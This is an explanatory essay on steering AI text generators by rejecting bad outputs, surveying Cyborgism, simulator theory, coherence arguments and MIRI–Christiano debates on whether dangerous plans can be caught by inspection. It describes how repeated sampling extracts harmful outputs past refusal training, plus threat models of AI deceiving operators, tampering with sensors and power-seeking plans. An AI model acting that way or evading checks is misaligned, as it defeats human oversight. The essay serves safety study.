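# Can an AI system without coherent goals be used safely by rejecting its bad outputs?

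## What it means to steer a system by rejecting its outputs

Steering by rejection means asking an AI system for many outputs, throwing away the ones that look bad and using the rest. The user doesn't need to control or understand what happens inside the system. Some AI safety researchers think this method could make even a very powerful text generator safe to use, if the generator has no stable goals of its own. Others expect it to fail, though they disagree about why.

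Suppose an engineer asks a language model for fifty designs of a pressure valve, reads them all, discards forty-nine and builds one. Many of the designs may be useless, and a few may be dangerous because the valve would jam when hot. A dangerous design causes harm only if the engineer overlooks the fault and builds the valve. How reliably can the engineer catch such faults, and does it help that the model was not trying to get a faulty valve built?

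### The loop of sampling and rejecting

The engineer is the *operator*, the person or organisation that prompts the system, judges its outputs and acts on them. The model is the *generator*, which produces candidate outputs. The *check* accepts or rejects each candidate. It may be a human reader, software tests, another model, or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The operator acts on a candidate that passes and otherwise draws a new one. Repeating this until one passes is called *resampling*. A *false acceptance* is a bad output that the check accepts. If no output takes effect before it is checked, a bad output can take effect only through a false acceptance.

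Programmers use this loop for ordinary work. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open coding model real software bugs to fix and checked its fixes with each project's own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

Two quantities determine how well the loop works. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is good, and *precision* is how often the operator can pick that candidate out. On mathematics problems where they had no automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model's candidates nearly always included the right answer, but the usual selection methods, a majority vote or a learned scoring model, mostly missed it. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the share of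 problems these methods got right rose by at most about one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Drawing more samples does not fix this. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a family of simple one-step tasks, that extra samples make a useful candidate more likely to appear but give the selector no new information for recognising it. Reliable checks are also scarce. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most domains have no perfect check, and that a finite test suite or a learned scorer measures a stand-in for correctness that a wrong answer can still satisfy.

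Operators can also reject parts of an output before it is finished. *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by NicholasKees and janus on using language models for safety research, describes a tool called Loom that displays a model's text as a branching tree. The user reads several continuations from any point, prunes those that no longer follow the line of thought, and continues from a better one. The user therefore largely determines the direction of the text.

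### Where the candidates come from

The generator in these arguments is usually a language model, and often a *base model*, which developers have trained only to predict text. In training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting well takes a good deal of ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that to continue the worked solution of a multiplication, a model needs some grasp of how to multiply, and to continue a story, it needs some model of what the characters want.

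To produce text, the software picks one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and gets the next prediction. A different choice early on changes every later prediction, so the same prompt can lead to very different texts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to give the same text every time, but the output of commercial services still varies at that setting, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Variation is useful for the loop because fifty identical designs would leave the engineer nothing to choose between.

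*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. A base model can already answer questions to some extent if the operator formats the prompt as a dialogue and samples the assistant's next turn. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters to make these turns more helpful and accurate and less often harmful. Marks and colleagues think of this as refining one character, the Assistant, of the many a base model can portray. They leave open whether anything apart from that character has aims.

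Post-training also makes the candidates more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) from its base version through successive stages of training. They drew sixteen outputs per prompt on fifteen kinds of task and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The finished assistant versions kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's diversity. Sixteen outputs from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 from the assistants. The assistants' wording still varied, but the content converged. The loss of diversity may be larger than measured, because all models ran at a lower temperature than the base model's developers recommend.

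Some of that loss is welcome, because some of the base model's variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop on a set of small programming tasks to real narrowing among correct outputs, but 83% of the drop on a test of following instructions. In story writing, an automatic judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the assistants' stories resembled one another far more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in story diversity for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and the larger assistants were generally less varied. An engineer who asks an assistant for fifty valve designs may therefore get the same few ideas reworded, though the designs would be better on average than a base model's.

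### Three meanings of "coherent goals"

Whether a generator has coherent goals depends on what "coherent" means, and writers on the subject use the word in at least three ways.

In decision theory, preferences are coherent when they don't contradict each other. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences, because no set of scores for the three drinks could match them. Coherent preferences can be written as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, and much early work on AI risk pictured a powerful system as maximising one such function. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* disputes that a useful AI has to be built that way, but claims only that nobody yet knows enough to rule out the alternatives.

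Coherence can also mean having the same aim on different occasions. A model that is coherent in this sense would push towards the same result in a hundred separate conversations. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have measured something related, by separating the consistent part of a model's errors from the part that varies between attempts. But an error can be consistent without any goal behind it, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

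The remaining sense is whether a system's parts work together or against each other. *Cyborgism* compares an agent's preferences to a conductor, because each step they influence achieves little alone and the power comes from many steps adding up. The essay judged the base models of 2023 to be weak by that standard. Each token such a model produces becomes evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, so one mistake makes further mistakes more likely and the text drifts off course.

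These properties can occur separately. A scheming character in a generated story may pursue one plan for ten pages and disappear at the next prompt. The combination of persistence and cooperation between parts matters most to an operator who relies on rejection. If fifty valve designs have unrelated faults, the operator can treat each as a separate inspection problem. But if the faults all served one purpose, and the next day's designs served it too, the operator could approve each part on its merits and still assemble something harmful. Here, "coherent goals" means aims that stay the same across runs and over time and that the system's actions jointly serve.

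### Two meanings of "misuse", and the arithmetic of repeated draws

An operator who uses a base model to design valves is misusing it in a harmless sense, because the model was trained to continue documents, not to design valves. The operator writes a document that a good design would plausibly complete and rejects the completions that fall short. The dispute about steering by rejection is mainly about this kind of misuse, where the operator means well.

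In AI safety, "misuse" more often refers to bad intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published safety strategy, defines it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Such a user can run the same rejection loop as the engineer, and the arithmetic doesn't change.

Let p be the chance that a single draw gives the output the operator wants. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the output appears at least once with probability

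1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a single draw, it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand draws and about a 95% chance in three thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version in which each prompt has its own probability of producing the output. They point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the released model receives billions a day, so a rare output can easily go unseen in testing.

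Asking repeatedly makes a harmful output more likely, even from models trained to refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five such models, all small by current standards. For each request, they compared one output at temperature zero with 10,000 random draws. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

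An automatic judge labeled outputs as harmful or harmless, and the formula also applies to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags outputs less often than that, at least for that model, but the higher figures may still be somewhat inflated.

Refusals of this kind come from post-training, which Shah and colleagues list as one protection among several, alongside monitoring and limits on who gets access. A base model has had no such training. If it has no goals, it also has no goal of preventing harm, so it does nothing to stop an operator who keeps sampling outputs. Like the engineer, a malicious operator still needs a way to tell outputs that work from failures that look plausible.

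The formula also helps explain a finding about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of post-training that rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes how this training raises the success rate of a single draw, but the base model overtakes the trained model when both get enough draws. For example, a base model might solve an easy problem in 30% of draws and a hard one in 0.1%, and training might change these rates to 90% and 0.001%. If the two problems are equally common, the trained model's average success rate on a single draw is 45%, compared with 15% for the base model. After 5,000 draws on each problem, the base model has almost certainly solved both, while the trained model has only about a 5% chance of having solved the hard one.

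Researchers disagree about how much such training adds beyond what a base model could already produce. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites one count on two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 draws per problem. Only 0–1% of the problems could be solved by the trained model but not by the base model. If that holds generally, an operator who has a good way to check outputs and is willing to draw many samples can get most of the benefit of this training from a base model.

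### Two meanings of "safe"

An operator who calls the loop safe may mean that no harmful output is ever acted on, which depends on the generator, the check and the operator's intentions. Or they may mean that nothing in the system is working against them, which depends only on the generator.

A generator might work steadily against its operator and achieve nothing because the check catches every attempt. A system with no hostile aims can still do great damage if people misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an AI agent that shares its users' goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

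When an honest operator uses a generator without goals, the system isn't hostile and the user isn't malicious. The remaining risk is roughly what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual release, to reduce that risk drastically, and they consider mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or a system that knowingly acts against its developer. Much of the disagreement among the three main views on steering by rejection is about whether this optimism also applies to a generator powerful enough to produce plans that no human could have devised.

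One view, close to that of *Cyborgism*, is that a human operator can safely steer a generator that has no goals and only simulates whatever kind of text the prompt implies, because the operator supplies the aims and rejects everything that does not serve them. A second view is that the plans themselves are dangerous, because a plan strong enough to achieve something very difficult may do terrible harm when people carry it out, even if nothing intended the harm and the plan passed every check. A third view is that a generator does not stay free of goals. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) warns that agents can arise among the characters it simulates or through later reinforcement learning.

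## The view that a generator without goals can be steered safely

Four premises make up the strongest version of this view:

1. The generator has no goals. It therefore has no goal of getting a bad output accepted, and its errors are not aimed at the check's weak points.
2. Errors that are not aimed at anything differ from draw to draw, so a fresh draw often removes them.
3. The operator keeps only the best output. Large variation between draws then helps, because it makes an excellent output more likely to turn up.
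4. The human supplies the goals, by writing the prompt and by choosing what to keep.

If all four claims are true, an engineer who asks for fifty valve designs gets fifty unconnected attempts. Most faults in one design will be missing from another, and the engineer alone decides what the valve is for. The fullest defence of these ideas comes from the pseudonymous researcher janus, who described language models as "simulators" in September 2022. In February 2023, janus helped turn that description into a working method in *Cyborgism*.

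### Language models as simulators

Early writers on AI risk mostly compared three designs. An agent pursues a built-in goal, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. *janus simulators*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example of each. An agent built to stop global warming works on that goal unsupervised, a genie can write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, and an oracle can suggest a plan for stopping global warming. janus argued that a language model like GPT-3 is instead a simulator, a system that has learned how some kind of process usually unfolds and can run such a process forward from any starting point.

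janus explains the idea by comparison with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does during an exam, but nobody says that the laws of physics failed the exam. In the same way, janus separates the model from the characters in its text, which janus calls *simulacra*. The model supplies the rule by which the text continues. A character in the text may have elaborate plans, but the same model will just as readily continue a story about someone with the opposite plans, or a weather report. When the scene ends, the character is gone, and nothing in the rule works to keep it.

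The reason to think the model itself has no goals is how it was trained. A base model learns by predicting existing text, so its predictions don't affect which text comes next. A weather forecaster who was paid for accuracy and could control the weather would do well to make every day the same. A base model has no such control over the text during training, so training never rewards it for making the text easier to predict. *Cyborgism* concludes that a base model will never make a less accurate prediction to steer the text. The essay adds in a note that the model's calculations at one token may still prepare for later tokens, because training also adjusts them to improve those later predictions.

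This argument is about what training rewards. Training might still produce a model that predicts well and also has preferences of its own, a possibility janus left open. The word "simulator" also describes a model's output better than the calculation behind it. To continue a long sum correctly, for example, a model may do the sum without simulating a person doing it.

### Why Cyborgism treats weaknesses as strengths

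*Cyborgism* responded to OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) to AI assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them. NicholasKees and janus expected that powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then, without making the takeover happen sooner.

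The base models of the time were poor research assistants. They drifted off task and lost track of long documents. They had no information about their circumstances beyond what was in the prompt, and the quality of their output varied greatly. The essay argues that each of these weaknesses, which someone building an assistant would try to fix, is an advantage when a person does the steering.

A small change to the prompt can send a base model's text somewhere completely different, so the operator can take a line of thought in any direction. An agent with preferences would keep steering the text back towards its own goals. The model's short memory also helps. People find it hard to drop an approach they have spent a month on, but an operator can delete the model's context and get a fresh attempt, or save a context that worked well and reuse it. And because a base model isn't tied to one character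 or situation, it will reason from premises that are false or even impossible.

The essay's case for high variance is that different users care about different outputs. A company selling a chatbot worries about the chatbot's worst answers, because each customer sees only one answer at a time, while a researcher who generates many outputs and keeps one cares about the best.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one generator's valve designs average 50 points for quality with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 40 with a standard deviation of 15, both normally distributed. An engineer who will generate only one design should use the first generator. But the best of fifty designs averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 61 points for the first generator and 74 for the second. Even with only four designs from each, the second generator's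 best is slightly better on average. However, its worst design out of fifty averages only about 6 points, compared with 39 for the first. The engineer benefits from the variation only if they can tell good designs from bad ones, and safety depends on the worst design they might accept.

### Steering by selection with Loom

In the summer of 2020, janus began spending hours a day on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3. The first continuation was usually far worse than what the model could produce with some luck, but each retry took fifteen seconds. So janus wrote a program that showed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and later built Loom, the branching interface described earlier.

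janus calls the resulting method "manual iterative rejection sampling". The next branching point is rarely more than a paragraph away. janus usually needs fewer than five continuations at each one but sometimes draws more than a hundred. janus writes very little of the text, often just half a sentence or a single word, and steers mostly by choosing. The largest tree made this way ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

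Besides removing mistakes, the operator can select continuations for their tone, plot or invented facts, and the rest of the text builds on each choice. This only works if the continuations differ, which is one reason janus almost always uses base models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras later measured how much of that variety post-training removes.

### The advice against agents, genies and oracles

The essay's main objection to repairing a base model's weaknesses is that the repairs would give it the abilities it lacks to be a dangerous agent. Research that makes a model stick to a goal, stay coherent over long tasks, keep track of its real circumstances and behave reliably will also help anyone trying to build a powerful autonomous system. The essay predicts that the period of safe use will be short, because an agent that threatens humanity will probably be close by the time an automated assistant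 is good enough to transform research.

They also claim that post-training gradually makes a model more goal-directed, but their support for this is thin. Their only evidence is their impression, from using ChatGPT and its base model, that ChatGPT plays one limited character who tries to answer questions and tends to answer them in the same way.

The essay argues that building genies and oracles takes nearly the same research as building agents, even though they look more modest. A genie needs all of an agent's skills to carry out its orders and differs mainly in stopping afterwards. An oracle has to do more than continue text, because correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a document that starts with a question might continue. Its developers must get it to try to answer well, break hard questions into parts, and keep up with current facts. The essay argues that this work would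 bring dangerous agents closer, even if the oracle itself could be made safe.

Usefulness and agency are hard to separate, as the essay shows with a missile. A better shape and more careful aiming make a missile more accurate, but only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind exactly. To improve accuracy further, the designer has to install a computer that corrects the course in flight. The missile is then more useful because it does some of the steering itself.

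### How the authors expect the method to fail

*Cyborgism* lists three ways its plan could fail. One is that it might not speed up alignment research enough to matter. *Cyborgism* admits that most of its evidence is anecdotal, and janus reports that GPT-3 was too weak to help much with research directly, although using it taught janus a lot about language models. A reader objected that the human part of the process would be the bottleneck. For example, if reading and choosing take half of a researcher's time, even an infinitely fast generator can at most double the researcher's speed.

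The plan might also lead directly to more capable agents. An operator's choices in Loom are a record of goal-directed steering, and the authors expect a constant temptation to train a model on such records to do the steering itself. That would save a great deal of effort and remove the human from the loop. janus's list of future improvements, in the essay's appendix, already includes custom models trained on interaction data and human feedback.

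The authors worry most that their tools would help other AI developers as much as they help safety researchers. They consider soft barriers, such as avoiding public demonstrations and not making tools that anyone can use without preparation, but expect these to become less effective as the methods improve. If soft barriers seemed too weak, they would keep much of the work secret and restrict access to the tools. They say they would have to be willing to shut the project down if the risk became too great.

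These failures concern whether the method helps the right people and whether it stays under human direction. None involves an operator who accepts a harmful output by mistake. That omission is understandable in a proposal about brainstorming with GPT-3, but anyone applying the argument to a much more powerful generator also has to deal with such mistakes.

It is unclear how many people still steer base models by hand in 2026. Reviews of AI safety research from 2023, 2024 and 2025 all link to *Cyborgism*, as does a conversation about digital minds published in April 2026. These links show continuing interest, but not necessarily regular use. Suitable models still exist, such as the base version in the open Olmo 3 family, which Karouzos and colleagues studied in 2026. But even janus had used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months before moving on to other work, and called that "largely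 a mistake". The bug-fixing experiments of Brown and colleagues used a different form of the loop, in which software tests choose among the branches and nobody has to read them.

### Whether intelligence requires goals

The first premise of the argument for safety by rejection would be false if every sufficiently capable system had to have goals. Many people in AI safety used to think that mathematics suggested this. Consider a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap they prefer. Starting with a glass of water, this person pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for water, and ends up with the same glass of water and three pennies less. *Coherence theorems* generalise this example. Roughly, they show that a chooser gives up something for nothing unless its decisions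 fit some utility function, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. A superintelligent system presumably wouldn't do that. So, the reasoning went, it would maximise a utility function, pursue some long-term goal, and gather resources and power to achieve it.

Rohin Shah, who is also the first-named author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, pointed out a gap between maximising a utility function and pursuing a goal. Let h be everything a system has observed and done so far, and let a be a possible next action. Now define

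U(h, a) = 1 if the system really would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps, the system's actual behaviour scores T, and any other behaviour scores less. So the system maximises this utility function whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises one, and so does a rock. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then knowing that a system maximises one doesn't help anyone predict whether it will seek power, deceive people or resist being switched off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly points out that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that whole history above every other.

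*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. Shah's function just copies the system's behaviour, so nobody could use it to predict what the system will do next without already knowing. A short description such as "keeps the tank at 60 degrees" lets us predict what a heating system will do on a day colder than any before. When a simple utility function predicts behaviour in new situations, it makes sense to say that the system has a goal. The theorems don't show whether developers will build such systems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, and treats coherence as a pressure towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes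 more likely.

The main reply to Shah is based on how AI systems are trained and doesn't need the theorems. People build these systems to get things done, and training often scores them by their results. A system that swaps drinks in a circle scores lower, so training tends to remove the habit. On long, difficult tasks, systems that notice obstacles and find ways around them score highest. Training for usefulness may therefore favor systems with goals, even if goals aren't logically required.

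Shah concedes much of this. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he says a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because of economic efficiency, and he doesn't claim to know how to build the alternatives. He later moved further toward this view, after coming to think that deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to general AI than he had assumed.

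The alternatives he sketches also look rather different from a base model with a human choosing among its outputs. One is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and has the common sense not to stop people from changing those instructions. Another is a collection of limited services. A planner might spend an hour producing a long-term plan, and a separate executor might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for the one after. Each could still be goal-directed within its hour, but neither would be pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Richard Ngo has also made a case for building intelligent but less agentic systems.

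A reader replied to Shah that systems without goals would have to be both safe and efficient, and that competition might push their developers back towards something close to a goal-directed agent. The reader added that schemes which keep humans in charge also keep human weaknesses, including vulnerability to manipulation and trouble cooperating. Shah mostly agreed that goal-directed systems have an advantage, but he hoped developers would give it up if someone could convince them that these systems have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe.

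Shah's argument therefore shows that the first premise is possible, but not that it is likely. A very capable generator without goals is conceptually possible, but whether anyone builds one, and keeps using it when rivals have agents, depends on training methods and on what developers believe about the risk.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that a generator's errors are not aimed at the check is most plausible for a base model, because of how it is trained. But a base model learns from text by people who did have aims, including advertisers, swindlers and students hiding a gap in a proof, so it learns what persuasive writing looks like. It may then produce a valve design with a report that skips over the design's weakest point, because many reports do. An engineer checking the design could easily miss that omission, even though nobody intended it to deceive them.

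A generator without goals may also repeat the same error from draw to draw. Imagine two such generators that both produce faulty valve designs 10% of the time. The first has an independent 10% chance of a fault on every draw, whatever the job. The second fails on every draw for one job in ten, such as when the valve has to work at high temperature, and never on other jobs. If an engineer draws five designs for a job, the chance that all five are faulty is 1 in 100,000 with the first generator and 1 in 10 with the second. The engineer can't tell the generators apart by their overall fault rate, because it is the same for both. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, would suggest that powerful models are more like the first generator, but only measurements can settle whether they are.

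Loom helps with one kind of repeated error, in which one mistake in a base model's text leads to more. An operator can remove them all by going back to the point before the first mistake and branching from there. This doesn't work if the same mistake appears in every branch.

The human may also not be the only source of goals, although *Cyborgism* says that in its ideal arrangement "the human is the only one steering". Picking one continuation out of five conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and picking one out of a hundred conveys at most about 6.6. A paragraph contains much more information than that, and the model determines the rest. janus likewise wrote that an operator can constrain any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once.

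The text can also change what the operator wants. Before Loom existed, a character in one of janus's generated stories mentioned a "Loom Space". janus steered the story towards an explanation, and one branch produced an operating manual for an interface that wove together alternative timelines. janus had not planned or expected a manual, but felt that it expressed an idea that had already been forming, and built Loom soon afterwards. This caused no harm and didn't require the model to have a goal, but it is hard to say that all the direction came from the human.

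Readers of the essay raised similar doubts. One said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person remains in control of such a combined system. Another described losing the sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. janus recognised the experience but had found that seeing several continuations at once weakens it, because each one then looks like an arbitrary choice among many. That is a point in favour of Loom over an ordinary chat window, which shows a single answer.

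Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if reviewers could also recognize bad outputs. An error can pass review even when nothing is trying to deceive the reviewer. Suppose a valve design specifies an alloy that expands slightly more than its housing when hot. Every dimension on the drawing is correct at room temperature, and the report is clear. Nobody has hidden the fault, but an engineer who doesn't think to calculate the expansion won't see it. The generator's lack of goals means only that nothing is trying to make such faults harder to spot, and how hard they already are to spot depends on the task and the engineer.

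Much of janus's experience comes from fiction and from exploring ideas, where the reader's reaction is close to being the standard of success, so it is limited evidence that an operator can catch bad outputs in other fields. A valve that looks sound to an engineer may still jam. *Cyborgism* proposes to use the method for alignment research, which it describes as wordy, philosophical and often lacking "contact with reality". In a field like that, a wrong idea can look right for a long time. The problem also gets worse as generators improve, because a powerful generator is most valuable when it produces something the operator could never have thought of, which is also when the operator's judgement is least reliable.

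## The view that the danger lies in the plans themselves

Some researchers think that an operator who asks a generator for something much harder than a valve, such as a cure for cancer, is in serious danger even if the generator has no goals. They argue that most plans that would achieve something very hard involve gaining resources and power, and that few of those plans respect human interests. They think this would be true even of a list of plans that no agent wrote, so the danger doesn't depend on the generator having goals.

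Much of the argument comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Ngo asked most of the questions. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to call anything in the conversation his main argument, because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo and would have made different ones to someone else.

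### A dangerous plan without a planner

Ngo described a system that makes much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at". An operator who rejects a generator's bad outputs uses it in much the same way. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the system selects the plans it shows people.

Yudkowsky thinks of the dangerous kind of work as a search for a plan whose results, if someone carried it out, would score highly on some measure. Something without a mind could do this search. He asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but if its builders' deaths would lead to more paperclips, it may well emit something that kills them.

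Having a person carry out the plan doesn't help if the person simply does what it says. Yudkowsky argued that if a system designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and types them into an email.

Ngo then suggested that a system might work out how to reach a goal in a situation that a user describes, without choosing its own outputs to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner could exist and might be noticeably less dangerous. But if an operator describes the actual world to it, the operator gets plans for the actual world, and a plan that would kill the people carrying it out in the described situation could also kill them in reality. When Shah and Yudkowsky returned to the subject that November, Yudkowsky denied that having humans carry out the plans was a significant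 improvement if the plans were strong enough to save the world.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, summed up this part of the argument as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". By consequentialism he means choosing steps for their results, not the moral theory. His example is a plan for getting rich by founding a company. Most such plans fail when something unexpected happens. A plan that worked almost every time would need ways of dealing with whatever went wrong, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' weaknesses. Soares considers such a plan frightening regardless of what produced it.

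Soares compares a plan like this to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors, and so needs ways to refocus and redirect its beam. People who try to stop the plan, or point it at something else, are also obstacles between it and its target. A plan that corrects for every other obstacle will tend to correct for them too, unless someone has managed to make an exception.

If Soares is right, a generator without coherent goals can produce an output that has something very like them, because all the steps of a good plan serve one end. This is a more serious problem for a long plan of action than for the design of a valve, which doesn't contain instructions for overcoming whoever tries to remove the valve.

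Yudkowsky also thinks people will need the frightening kind of plan. He expects that within about three months to two years of the first very powerful AI, too many other groups will be able to build one that destroys the world. The first developers would therefore have to use theirs for something drastic enough to prevent that, which he calls a pivotal act. In his view, safe systems that can't do this don't solve the problem. Someone who doubts that the world needs a pivotal act can accept most of what he says about plans and still find plenty of uses for a generator of weaker ones.

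### One hundred plans to cure cancer

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the blogger Raemon paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because almost any large project goes better with more money, equipment and influence. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because avoiding damage to anything people care about adds a very long list of conditions to the simple instruction "get more power".

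Those conditions quickly reduce the share of good plans. If it takes k extra bits of information to specify that a plan must respect human interests, roughly one working plan in 2^k respects them. With made-up values for k, that is one plan in 1,024 if k = 10 and about one in a million if k = 20.

Suppose a careful researcher builds an oracle and asks it for 100 plans. The researcher intends to read them all, throw away the unfriendly ones and carry out one of the rest. Wentworth thinks many people picture this and assume that perhaps half of the plans will be reasonable. Raemon raises two objections.

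The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly. A plan might begin by pooling tumour samples from every hospital in the world, then put one organisation in charge of the data, then give that organisation authority over which treatments hospitals may use. Each step would have a good medical reason, so a reader could approve all of them and only later notice that nobody can overrule the organisation any more.

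Even a reader who never makes a mistake may have to read a great many plans. If one plan in 1,024 is good, a set of 100 has only about a 9% chance of containing a good one, and the reader will need to read 1,024 on average to find the first. At a week per plan, that takes nearly twenty years. A reader who makes mistakes also risks accepting a bad plan, and that risk grows with every bad plan they read.

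Raemon also doubts that training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans would help. This training might remove the obviously harmful plans and leave harmful ones that look fine.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a generator draws evenly from all possible plans. The numbers above would apply only if it did. A base model writes the kind of plan that people write, and when people write about curing cancer, they propose drug trials and screening programmes, not seizing control of hospitals.

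However, human-sounding plans for curing cancer have mostly failed. Suppose 99.9% of a generator's plans are conventional and each has a one in ten million chance of working, while the other 0.1% seek power and each has a one in a thousand chance. Then about 91% of the plans that work seek power. With different numbers, nearly all the plans that work could be conventional. Wentworth doesn't give the numbers, and they could differ greatly between cancer, malaria and climate change.

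A reader of Raemon's post added that plans for very hard tasks may be too long to write down. A biologist can't list in advance what to do after every possible result of every experiment. An oracle would have to answer with something like "build this reasoning system and let it decide", or give one step at a time and ask for the latest observations. In the first case, the inspector has to judge that system instead of a plan. In the second, the inspector sees only the next step and may not understand what it is for. The reader thought curing cancer might be an exception, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

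### Judging a plan by reading it

Yudkowsky expanded on the first of Raemon's objections in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects powerful AI to kill everyone. He claims that people can't inspect the output of such a system and determine whether its consequences will be good. The system considers options that nobody would think of, and its outputs affect a world that people only partly understand. People want its help because it knows things they don't, which is also why they can't foresee everything its plan would do. He concludes that such a system can't produce an output that people could check first and then use to save the world.

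Some items on the list apply only to a system with aims, such as the warning that an AI that understands its own situation can choose outputs that deceive its operators. The argument about inspection doesn't depend on aims or deception. Yudkowsky points out that people in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't be able to see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of nature they didn't know.

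Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim about inspection probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A physicist may need years to find a result that colleagues can confirm in weeks. Christiano presents this as a matter of experience and gives little argument for it. He adds that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on it.

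He also argues that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly, so safety doesn't depend on one drastic act. He expects early systems to carry out big projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks that gave quick feedback. People would then have many modest outputs to check instead of a single plan for remaking the world.

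But Christiano accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. In a footnote, he lists among the difficulties in alignment an AI that uses facts unknown to humans to tamper with sensors, so that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. He also lists bad actions whose effects nobody can recognise for many years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly talking about different kinds of checking. Engineers usually check a valve design by building one, heating it and seeing whether it jams, not just by reading the drawing. Much of the experience Christiano appeals to includes such tests, where a failure destroys only a prototype. Yudkowsky is talking about judging a plan before anyone acts on it, because he expects no chance to try again after the first serious failure. So experience in research and development supports Christiano on outputs that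 people can test on a small scale, but much less on plans they can only read.

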